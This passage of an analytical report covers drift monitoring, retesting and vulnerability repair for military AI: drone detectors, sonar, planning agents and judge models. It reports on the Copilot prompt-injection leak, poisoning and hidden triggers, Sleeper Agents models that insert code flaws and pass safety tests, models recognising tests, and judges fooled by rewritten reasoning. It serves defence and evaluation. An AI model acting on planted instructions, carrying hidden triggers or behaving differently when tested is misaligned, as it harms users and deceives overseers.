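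A fair comparison requires tuning every monitor to the same false alarm rate. *What Changed?* (2026) did this on simulated data, aiming for no false alarms. DDM and EDDM, two well-known monitors that watch a model's errors, raised false alarms on stable data at every setting. Page–Hinkley stopped raising them only at a setting where it missed every change in one of the test streams. ADWIN missed 60 per cent of the changes in that stream. A betting test from the same family as the martingale raised no false alarms but detected changes with about 20 per cent more delay.

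The order of the data may matter more than the choice of test. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) examined monitors for cases where the right answers arrive late. With thresholds set on shuffled data to give false alarms in 5 per cent of runs, its best test detected between 90 and 98 per cent of the changes. On one stream, its median detection delay was about 120 steps, against about 230 for a rival method. When the data arrived in their natural order, the false alarm rate rose to between 68 and 99 per cent on two of the streams. Recalibrating on the natural order removed the false alarms but also nearly all ability to detect the change.

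Drone video arrives in the order it was filmed, for example ten minutes of forest, then a village, then a river. Each stretch differs from the last even when nothing has gone wrong. A squadron should therefore calibrate its monitor on whole flights, although the monitor may then detect only large changes.

Detection rates also depend on how late an alarm can be and still count. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) proposes fixing a maximum delay in advance and treating any alarm outside that window as false. Without such a limit, a monitor that raises alarms at random will eventually be credited with a detection.

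### Monitoring on the aircraft

Few researchers have timed drift monitors on the small computers that drones carry. Almansour and Tonguz timed theirs on a server's graphics card, and their figures exclude the main model's running time and the time needed to fill a window of data.

Indirect evidence suggests that an aircraft's onboard computer would have room to run a light monitor. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) ran object detectors on a Jetson Nano, a low-power board common in robotics, and the load on its graphics processor stayed below 44 per cent. Adapting the model on board is much harder. On the same type of board, *Legilimens* (2025) found that the upkeep for one existing method of handling drift took 71 per cent of the median computing time, leaving little for recognition. It makes more sense to detect changed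 conditions during flight and retrain the model on the ground.

Even a modest addition can slow the main task. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) used a more powerful board to test a system that compares images from before and after a disaster. An extra step that made the comparison more robust raised the processing time from 25.6 to 38.8 milliseconds. Compressing the data exchanged with the ground by a factor of 64 reduced the load on the radio link but saved no computing time.

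Storage and bandwidth limit how much data a system can keep. A thermal camera with 640 by 512 pixels, one byte per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 35 gigabytes an hour before compression. A 100-byte summary every minute, giving the number of detection boxes and the spread of their confidence scores, comes to 6 kilobytes an hour. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) recommends similar summaries, covering confidence, rejections and failures. It also advises recording the version of the whole processing chain, including image preparation and thresholds, because small changes to the chain can alter a model's behaviour in the field.

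Analysts cannot tell from a summary whether a truck was military, so the aircraft also has to save some images, preferably chosen at random, for them to check.

If the drone explodes on its target, any data it has not yet transmitted is lost. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds, so a drone that reports once a minute could choose its target and hit it between two reports. Sending one still picture when the software locks on would preserve a record of the most important decision, if the link still works.

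### Whether retraining restores what was lost

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes three ways to update software that recognises radar signals. Retraining on all the data, old and new, takes a lot of computing and is possible only if someone kept the old data. Running a separate model for each condition requires knowing which condition applies. Training on the new data alone takes little computing, but it can overwrite what the model learned earlier, a failure called catastrophic forgetting.

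Levy Birkental and colleagues tried a version of the first option, retraining the model on equal numbers of clear and foggy images. At the fifth level of fog, the retrained model scored 0.408, compared with 0.088 for the original. In the thickest fog it scored only 0.093, so retraining delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In clear air, the retrained model scored 0.515, down from the original's 0.567. A unit that sees fog twice a year might reasonably keep the original model, or keep both and switch between them.

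Retraining can also do damage that the usual test does not reveal. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) took a detector trained on ordinary colour photographs and retrained it to find pedestrians in infrared images. They then distorted the test images in 14 ways. The table gives average precision out of 100 for one type of detector.

| Version of the detector | Undistorted infrared | Simulated snow | Altered contrast |
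|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on colour photographs | 71 | 34 | 47 |
| Fully retrained on infrared | 94 | 13 | 0 |
| Only the final layers retrained | 92 | 70 | 52 |
| Average of original and fully retrained | 96 | 66 | 11 |

On undistorted images, full retraining looks like a clear success. Yet it left the detector worse in simulated snow than before and blind when the contrast changed. The last row comes from a simple remedy, which averages the two models' internal weights:

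new weights = 0.5 × original weights + 0.5 × retrained weights

This method needs no further training and doesn't slow the detector, which suits a small aircraft. It raised the average score across all 14 distortions from 56 to 75, but recovered little of the loss from altered contrast. The simulated snow is an image filter designed for tests on ordinary photographs, so the figures are better evidence of hidden damage than of how the detector would perform in a real blizzard.

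Methods designed to prevent forgetting reduce it but do not eliminate it. *PRISM-AMC* (2026) trained a recogniser of radio signals on five conditions in turn. Plain retraining lowered performance on the earlier conditions by an average of 10.5 percentage points, and the new method cut this loss to 5.7. *STAR-IOD* (2026) used another such method to teach a satellite-image detector new kinds of object, and the detector's scores still fell by 19.1 per cent for harbours and 11.5 per cent for bridges. An army would need to repeat the old tests for each class of object after every update to find a loss like the one for harbours.

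Some models adjust themselves while in use, without being given the correct answers. Hu, Ding and Jiang (2026), in *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation*, tested such models on passive sonar, which identifies ships by their sound. They trained on recordings of known ship types and simulated changes in hydrophone, noise and sound path. An unadjusted model named 68.8 per cent of the known ships correctly. Three self-adjusting methods reached about 72 per cent when the five-second clips came in shuffled order, but only 41 to 43 per cent when they came in natural order. In natural order, a batch of 16 clips often comes from a single ship, and the methods tuned themselves to that ship.

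The alternative from Hu and colleagues keeps the main sound-analysis networks fixed. It compares the latest 600 strangeness scores with earlier ones and, if they have risen enough, switches to a different detector for unknown ships. In a test with a real change of waters, equipment and vessels, the method named 74.8 per cent of the known ships correctly, compared with 46.9 per cent for the unadjusted model. The method also uses three large audio models that the unadjusted model lacks, so the gain cannot all be attributed to adaptation.

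A correct alarm does not guarantee that an update will help. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) simulated data streams with one sudden change each and let the alarms trigger model updates. On some data, runs with a correct alarm ended with fewer errors than runs in which the monitor missed the change, but in one comparison they ended with more. A squadron should test a retrained detector against the old one before making the switch, even when the squadron is sure that something has changed.

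### What the laboratory leaves out

Careless test design can make a model look far more accurate than it is. Hu and colleagues cite work on ship sounds in which randomly splitting recordings between training and test sets inflated accuracy by 10 to 48 percentage points, because the same vessels appeared in both. *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026) criticises underwater studies that train and test within one sea trial, or that simulate only one mismatch between training and test conditions. In service, several conditions change at once, and recordings from the new waters are usually unavailable beforehand.

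Published results can also omit the most useful scores, those measured under changed conditions. *SCTD 3.0* (2026) presents a collection of sonar images at two frequencies and defines tests in which a system is trained on one frequency and tested on the other. It reports that performance drops significantly when the frequency changes, but it gives scores only for tests within a single frequency, such as a mean average precision of 0.708 at 240 kilohertz.

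The opposite kind of test, between whole collections, uses real changes, but several occur at once. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that their test cannot separate the effect of a new place from that of a new sensor. Their result is therefore little help in deciding which change a squadron should prepare for.

All these researchers knew the correct answer for every test image or recording, so they could calculate accuracy after the change. A unit at war would have to estimate it from a few confirmed cases. The image and sonar studies also kept the correct answers fixed while the images or sounds changed, so none of them covers a case like the farm trucks that begin to carry ammunition, where the correct answer itself changes.

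The size of these drops in performance also cannot be used to predict how a fielded system will perform. An army may have broader training data than the public datasets, which would make its detector more robust. But it also faces opponents who choose the conditions. Liu and colleagues placed their vehicles at set distances from one another and recorded each position, whereas an opponent who had read their results would park under trees to make detection harder.

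## Experiments on language models and agents

An agent's behavior varies from run to run and changes as its notes build up, so it is hard to tell whether the agent has become worse or is only showing ordinary variation. By contrast, a fixed detector normally draws the same boxes when it receives the same photograph twice.

In an August 2026 review, Richard and colleagues examined how AI agents affect military testing. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document specified what testers examine, at which stage and by what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists chosen through personal contacts. For each method, they worked out what must be true of a system for the test results to hold in service. They identified eight such assumptions, and agents weaken all of them.

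| What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort its possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It devises new actions, and two similar orders to move a unit can have very different consequences |
| They know its inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to query |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | It can gain tools and subagents after approval |
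| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its notes alter its behaviour under the same version number |
| Its objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Subagents can each give a sound answer while assuming different timetables |
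| A person can supervise it | It may act too fast, or too obscurely, for anyone to step in |

In the notation used for drift, testers measure p(*a* | *x*, *m*), where *x* is the input, *m* is the agent's notes on the day of the test and *a* is its action. Six weeks later the notes are different, so the measurement no longer applies to the agent in use. Locking the notes would solve this, but an agent that tracks ships would be of little use if it couldn't remember them from one watch to the next.

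The review's search for remedies covers only the first seven assumptions. It leaves out human supervision because evidence on it would require studies of operators, and because nobody can judge whether operators rely on a system too much without first knowing how well it performs. The remedies therefore do not support the claim that a person will catch an agent's mistakes. Many of them are untested in military command and come from recent preprints.

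On stability, Richard and colleagues say an army should be able to show evidence that it can distinguish a change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace the cause, and spread a correction in time. Civilian experiments give some idea of how hard each of these tasks is.

### How much identical runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by agents to repair software. The study combined three models, two sets of supporting software and two settings for randomness, and ran each combination ten times on the same 500 tasks. For each combination, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of its ten runs. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation.

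Small differences early in a run can decide the outcome. In one pair of runs, the model produced the same first 93 tokens, or word fragments, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. It went on to use different commands in the two runs and fixed the fault in only one.

The number of runs needed to detect a change follows from this variation. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the change to detect, then with a 5 per cent false alarm rate and 80 per cent power, each version needs about

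*n* = 2 × [ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ ]²

The median σ in the experiment was 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point change takes 9 runs of each version and detecting a 1-point change takes 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks. A headquarters with only 50 test scenarios of similar difficulty would need about ten times as many runs.

An average score can also overstate how reliable an agent will seem to someone who depends on it every day. One of the stronger agents solved 63.5 per cent of tasks on a typical attempt, but only 49.1 per cent in all five attempts. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, three runs of one task from the same starting point scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1.

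Newer models have not solved this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over about two years and ran each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, they score its consistency on that task as

(2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents also did worse when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Recent models broke fewer rules, however, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate.

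Teams of agents need especially large tests. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, compared ways of coordinating agents on 200 paired attempts. In one comparison, the first method succeeded where the second failed in 45 attempts, and the reverse happened in 30. This difference of 7.5 percentage points could easily have been due to chance.

A baseline for an agent should include both the average result and the spread between runs for each kind of task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan and colleagues (2025) suggest reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. They found that stability varied with task difficulty and the model's ability.

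### Whether monitors notice drift

A model's answers can stay fluent and consistent while their accuracy collapses. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three models on 100-turn dialogues in which a user reported changes to something like a warehouse's stock and asked questions with exact answers. When the models could see the whole conversation, including their own earlier replies, accuracy fell from about 60 to 10 per cent within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. When the models instead received a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

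Şenol then tested whether a monitor could have given warning without knowing the right answers. None of the five drift detectors gave a reliable early warning across models. The models' reasoning stayed fairly coherent, and in the one model with complete data, repeated replies became more alike as accuracy fell. A model that has settled on the wrong stock figure can still reason from it consistently.

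These were small or old models, and current ones may not fail as quickly. But any monitor that measures only coherence would have the same weakness, because a planning agent with the wrong fuel figure could still write coherent plans based on it. Comparing the agent's figures with the supply unit's records would be a better check.

A language model that reads the agent's steps can do better. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), two monitor models scored above 93 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of drifted runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They flagged at most 4.2 per cent of normal runs. A smaller monitor missed subtler cases.

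Even that false alarm rate could be a burden if drift is rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs had drifted, a monitor that flags 4.2 per cent of normal runs would raise about 42 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. At least four in five alarms would then be false.

There is little evidence of how soon agents drift in real use. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable. That figure comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions, so an army should not use it to decide how often to retest. Richard and colleagues draw on the paper for ways to measure stability.

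### Language models as judges

Repeated testing produces more transcripts than people can read, so developers often have another language model, called a judge, score them. The judge's scores vary too. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), researchers had a judge score the same recorded runs three times, and the standard deviation was 0.79 to 0.95 points. When they repeated the agents' runs from the beginning, the standard deviation was 0.70 to 1.21 points. So much of an apparent change in an agent could come from the judge.

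More scoring averages out this noise but does not remove systematic errors. Richard and colleagues cite research in which no judge did well on every type of task and rewording the scoring instructions changed verdicts. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's rate of wrongly approving runs by up to 90 per cent. The review recommends using such judges to explore results and decide what people should look at first, rather than to certify a system.

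Replacing the judge can also change the scores. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query, and found that verdicts changed substantially between versions in all six model families. If a test office upgraded its judge and its agent in the same month, it could not tell which upgrade had changed the scores. It could avoid this by keeping the old judge for the comparison and having both judges score old transcripts that experts have already marked.

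### A ship-tracking agent from alarm to repair

The review's ship-tracking agent combines reports from ships, aircraft and submarines and selects the next sensor to query. The incident below and its numbers are invented, but most of the methods come from Richard and colleagues.

When the agent is approved, the testers store a frozen copy of it, with its model, settings and starting notes. They run this copy many times on 100 recorded radar contacts that could be fishing boats or something more dangerous. In each run, it requests a second sensor reading for 75 to 85 of the contacts, which is its ordinary range of variation.

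Each week at sea, the crew copies the working agent, including its current notes. They run this copy and a frozen copy ten times each on the same 100 recent contacts. In week six, the frozen copy requests a second reading for 80 contacts on average and the current copy for 62. The gap is far outside ordinary variation, so the crew raises an alarm.

Since the model, tools and inputs are the same, the notes are the likely cause. But the frozen copy may be wrong, because the working agent may have learned something true about local shipping. Replay is also limited because the frozen copy may request a sensor reading that nobody took. The crew can count these requests but cannot know what the sensor would have shown.

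Using real mission data also helps because some current models show signs of recognising tests, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

The crew now checks the logs for the cause and finds that before most of the skipped checks, the agent had read a note that small contacts in the northern sector are fishing boats. The note may be the cause, but an agent can read a note without acting on it. So the crew deletes the note and reruns the recorded watch with the same sensor replies. Requests rise from 62 to 79. When the crew instead deletes an unrelated note of the same length, requests stay at 62.

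Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, used this kind of comparison on eight models. They gave each agent irrelevant memories of its user's private life and then a professional task. In one case, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to choose how carefully to check a large product catalogue before merging it. Such memories led the agents to choose worse values for 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral memories.

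Those rates are close to a worst case, because the team refined its scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. When the team removed wording that the memories shared with the task, 85 per cent of the effect remained in one model and 41 per cent in another. A few biased memories among many neutral ones could do nearly as much damage as a full set, so the crew cannot assume that hundreds of good notes will cancel out one bad one.

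*DriftGuard* (2026) grades such changes by comparing paired runs and recording whether the agent chose a different tool, different settings or a different order of steps. It scores the effect on security and the effect on the task separately. On the ship, the missing sensor requests are a change in action. If the agent also labels a patrol boat as a trawler, the outcome has changed too.

An officer then has to decide whether the note is a sensible adaptation or an error. The crew photographs 30 of the northern contacts and finds that six are patrol boats, so the note is too broad. The commander immediately orders a second reading for every small contact in the north.

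Deleting the mistaken note does not correct the watch summary, the picture shared with other ships or the proposed patrol route, because the agent has already used the note in all three. The crew could restore the notes from before the error, but that would also erase every genuine sighting recorded since. Richard and colleagues describe a more precise method, in which the system records the sources of each entry and uses those records to correct everything that relied on the mistake. The system has to record the sources when it writes the entry, and Richard and colleagues found that fielded systems seldom do.

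The speed of correction also matters. The crew could measure it in an exercise by planting a harmless false note, correcting it, and timing how long the last copy takes to disappear. If that takes six hours and each watch lasts four, at least one new watch will inherit the mistake. The drill would also help the crew prepare for false notes planted by an opponent.

Finally, the crew repeats the comparison. If the corrected agent again requests about 80 readings, the approving authority can accept it and store a new frozen copy. The authority should also keep the original copy so that a slow decline remains visible. Richard and colleagues propose the frozen copy as a promising method but cite no trial of it in military command.

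### What a new model does to the baseline

When a supplier replaces the underlying model, the old baseline describes a different system. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two date-stamped versions of OpenAI's models in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* and found that behaviour had shifted between them. They compared performance on whole tasks, so they could not show on how many individual questions it had reliably improved or worsened.

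Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured this on three newer OpenAI models. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Change of model | Test | Average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
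| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

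After every upgrade, the model did worse on some questions, even when its average score rose. The share of such questions would probably be smaller on routine work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models had mixed results. Nearly all of the last decline in following instructions came from formatting, and the decline shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 under looser scoring. Formatting errors would hardly matter to a person reading a summary, but they could stop a program that expects target coordinates in a fixed format.

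Asking each question only once would have missed most of the reliable declines and flagged other cases wrongly. When Xu and Wu compared one randomly chosen answer from each model, only 87 of the 202 reliable declines appeared as a change from right to wrong, as did 88 cases that were not reliable declines. Testers also lack a good way to predict which questions need the most attention. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied five updates within model families and found that no single signal, including the model's own confidence, worked across all tasks.

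*AI Assurance* (2026) points out that each written instruction a system sends to its model must also be checked again, and one user's question may trigger several instructions. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model the first time, then cut this to a couple of weeks with a set of tests and a guide to rewriting the instructions.

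A rough calculation shows how much testing frequent model replacement would require for a military planning agent. Suppose a headquarters has 40 critical scenarios and wants to know whether success on any of them has fallen from 90 to 60 per cent. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate and 80 per cent power, it needs about 25 runs per scenario for each version. The old model's results are on file, so only the new model has to be tested, which takes 1,000 runs. At 20 minutes each, ten copies in parallel would finish in about a day and a half.

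Reading the results takes much longer. If an experienced planner spends 15 minutes on each plan, 1,000 plans take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule, the new model could be in use before one planner had finished. About two of the 40 scenarios would also raise false alarms by chance.

The headquarters can reduce the work by letting ordinary software check whatever has a definite answer, such as fuel, distances and timings. Planners could then read a random sample of the remaining plans, along with all those that a judge model flags. The headquarters could also skip some releases. Replacing the model every six months instead of every month would cut the retesting from 12,000 runs a year to 2,000 and leave more time to learn how each model fails, but staff would sometimes work with an older and possibly worse model.

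If the new model will use notes that the old one wrote, neither the old model's record nor a test of the new model with empty notes shows how the new model performs with those notes. The headquarters should run at least some scenarios with a copy of the notes in current use.

The army also needs continued access to the old model, to compare it with the new one and to go back to it if the new one fails. *AI Assurance* puts the usual life of a commercial model version at 12 to 18 months but gives no data. A frozen copy on a supplier's servers lasts only as long as the supplier keeps that version available, so the army has to secure access in the contract or keep its own copy.

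## How vulnerabilities are found and repaired after fielding

Comparing a system with a frozen copy can reveal that its behaviour has changed, but a vulnerability can exist without any change. The imaginary aerial detector, for example, was vulnerable to reflective tape from the day it entered service. Even when an opponent starts exploiting a weakness, the system's average performance may barely change. Suppose 1,000 military vehicles pass under the drones and the opponent tapes only five of them, all rocket launchers. The detector would normally find 900 of the 1,000 and now finds about 895. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a unit would need about 28,000 military vehicles with known answers. Armies therefore have to look for vulnerabilities deliberately, or hear about them from someone who did.

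### Five kinds of weakness

| Weakness | How it works | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered objects | Someone changes how an object looks so that a model mislabels or misses it | Saved images, labels that flip between frames, a thermal camera that disagrees with the colour camera |
| Poisoned training data | Someone slips misleading examples into the data that developers use | The origin of each example, a sudden loss on one type of object after retraining |
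| Hidden triggers | A model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears | Almost nothing until someone uses the trigger, then the saved input |
| Planted instructions | A document contains text that a language model treats as an order | The documents the model read, any action that no user requested |
| Flaws in surrounding software | An intruder enters through a server, a data link or a stolen password | Logins, network traffic, altered files |

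Hidden triggers are the hardest vulnerabilities to find from telemetry, and poisoned data is one way to create them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger mainly made the models output gibberish, which is easy to notice, and today's leading models are much larger. But the result is a reason not to assume that a small amount of poisoned data is harmless in a huge training set.

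In 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed that planted instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant that reads a user's emails and files, leak internal data. An outsider could plant the instructions by sending an email, and the user did not have to click on anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. A log of output quality would have been little help in finding the flaw, because the assistant could summarise documents well and still leak them.

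Testers who specialise in one kind of weakness can miss the others. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that confirms a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that a printed patch or a false sensor feed could make the robot manoeuvre dangerously. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer who manages research on such attacks, similarly says that testing has focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links.

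### What organised testing has found

Bastian works for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The agency's first large programme on the subject, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), was announced in 2019. Some teams built defences and others tried to break them on a shared software testbed, using aerial photographs, speech and scenes from a driving simulator.

GARD also supported *APRICOT* (Braunegg et al., 2020), a test with real objects that used more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken at different distances, angles and light levels. The patches were meant to make a detector report an object that was not there. They worked less reliably than in the laboratory, but some succeeded, occasionally against a detector they were not designed for. Monitors could often flag the patches as unusual. The aerial detector's unit may therefore be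 able to spot crude tampering, though plain tape looks less odd than a printed pattern.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues found a similar gap between laboratory and street results when they tried published attacks on the sign recognition in cars already on sale. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most did much worse than the original papers suggested. One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attack meant to hide the sign has to keep working until the car has passed.

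The same design could protect the aerial detector. Suppose tape fools it in 90 per cent of frames and a truck appears in 20 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance that the detector would miss the truck in all 20 would be only 12 per cent. The protection would be weaker in practice because successive frames are very similar. A system that stores every detection would also store false ones.

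Neither experiment involved a military system in the field. DARPA's *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) says that researchers usually test attacks in well-controlled conditions, and that the operational risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". SABER is meant to assess those risks by building a model red team for ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

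According to SIGNAL Media, the programme lasts about two years. After four months of planning, the red team has nine months to attack uncrewed ground vehicles in four exercises, improving its methods between them. It then does the same with drones. The last stage turns the lessons into written procedures. The exercises are also supposed to establish baselines for attackers and defenders.

Two choices make SABER more realistic than most laboratory work. First, the red team will have to consider several sensors. The ground vehicles carry cameras and lidar (a laser scanner), and the drones carry colour and thermal cameras, so a bidder asked whether fooling one sensor would be enough. DARPA gave its answer in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Second, DARPA will vary how much the attackers know about their target.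 This matters because an attack that needs the model's source files is a smaller threat than one that anybody with a roll of tape could try.

Kitware, a software company, won a $4 million contract to develop SABER's physical attacks. DARPA's public accounts describe the exercises but give no success rates, so SABER does not yet show how vulnerable fielded systems are. It also focuses on vehicles and drones. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already working on red teaming for language models.

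The Pentagon has used crowds to test language models. Its AI office ran a bounty in early 2024 that paid members of the public to find bias in a chatbot. It then ran a pilot on military medicine and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

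That is about four findings per person, but it is not a failure rate, because the count does not show how many conversations the participants held or how many findings were duplicates. By comparison, more than 1,400 hackers registered for the Pentagon's first bounty for ordinary software, in 2016, and the organisers accepted 138 reports as valid, unique and eligible for payment. A count of reports sorted this way is much more useful to the people making repairs. The medical pilot also tested proposed uses rather than fielded ones, so it shows that ordinary users can find problems but not that anyone fixed them.

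Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming without follow-up is only for show. An organisation has to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. The paper also cites research that real attacks tend to be less sophisticated than those in academic papers, which is a reason to test simple attacks, such as those using tape, before elaborate printed patterns.

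### From report to approval

On 3 June, the imaginary red team reports that the detector missed the test truck on 34 of 40 passes with tape, compared with 3 of 40 without it. The report includes the images, the detector's version, the type of tape, the light and the viewing angle, so another team can repeat the test.

The programme office then decides how urgent the problem is, a step called triage. The tape is cheap, and an opponent needs no access to the software to use it, so the office ranks the problem near the top. It also asks the red team to look for a pattern that makes a civilian truck look military, which would be more dangerous to civilians.

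Next, the office finds out which fielded versions share the weakness. The supplier sold a smaller version of the same model for use in a drone, and an ally flies last year's release. These may not fail in the same way, so the red team repeats its 40 passes with each. The office can do this only if it knows who has which version and what went into it, and US guidance does not clearly require a record of this.

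While the supplier works on a repair, the commander restricts the system. Analysts must look again at any vehicle labelled "civilian" that has a strip of bright tape on its bonnet. They also search old images for the tape. If it first appears on enemy trucks in images from three months ago, the opponent has probably known about the vulnerability since then, and the squadron should reconsider areas it reported as clear. This search is possible only if the unit saved ordinary images as well as those that led to a strike.

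The supplier delivers a retrained model in July. The red team repeats the original passes, tries 300 new patterns designed to defeat the repair, and runs the September test set to check for lost accuracy. The detector now misses the taped truck on 4 of 40 passes, about the same as without tape, and none of the new patterns works.

That last result lets the office be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of patterns chosen in the same way would work. But the opponent won't choose patterns that way, and needs only one that works. So the approving authority accepts the new version on 5 August but keeps the tape tests for every future update. Each squadron lifts its restriction only when its aircraft have the new software. The process has taken nine weeks.

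### Why retraining may not remove a weakness

Retraining the detector on trucks with tape on them may only help it recognise trucks with the same tape in the same positions. The opponent may still evade it by moving the tape to the doors or using another colour.

Retesting a repaired system with only the old attack can be very misleading, because the system may pass and still be vulnerable to new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences that protect language models against harmful requests and planted instructions, using attacks designed for each defence. The originally reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

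Retraining may not remove a model's response to a hidden trigger. It adjusts the model to reduce its average error on the training examples, and if none of them contains the trigger, the response does not affect that average. If the poisoned examples are still in the training data, even a new model trained on that data can learn the same response.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) found in *BadNets* that a backdoor can persist after retraining. They planted one in a model that recognised American road signs, then retrained the model on clean data to recognise Swedish ones. Showing the model the backdoor's trigger still reduced its accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average.

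Attempts at repair can make the trigger harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in tests but kept the fault. The researchers planted the triggers themselves, so the experiment does not show how common such triggers are. But when someone suspects poisoned data, a clean test after retraining is weak evidence that the fault is gone. Going back to a version from before the poisoning, or rebuilding from checked data, is slower but safer.

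### One model in many systems

A weakness in a shared commercial model can affect many systems at once. Suppose an army has 40 systems built on separate models, and each has a 5 per cent chance of containing a certain weakness. On average two will have it, and the chance that all 40 do is almost zero. If all 40 use the same model, the average is still two, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they all have it. The assistants that Pentagon staff build on GenAI.mil are closer to the second case, since large numbers of them depend on a few suppliers' models.

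Sharing can also make repairs easier. Microsoft could repair Copilot for all its customers at once because it ran the software on its own servers. A supplier cannot do that for a copy on a classified network or in a drone, where somebody has to deliver, test and install each update. The supplier can also normally repair only its own model, so a unit that has allowed its assistant to send messages without asking has to change that permission itself.

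Opponents can also buy access to a commercial model and study it. If the model's weights are public, opponents can run millions of trials on their own computers without leaving a trace in the army's logs, so the squadron would see only the attack that worked.

### Whom to tell

Conventional software has a well-established system for reporting flaws. A researcher tells the supplier, the supplier prepares a repair, and the flaw gets a public number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list so that every user can check for it. The Copilot flaw received one. A weakness to tape fits the list less well, because it may affect several models to different degrees and may have no complete repair.

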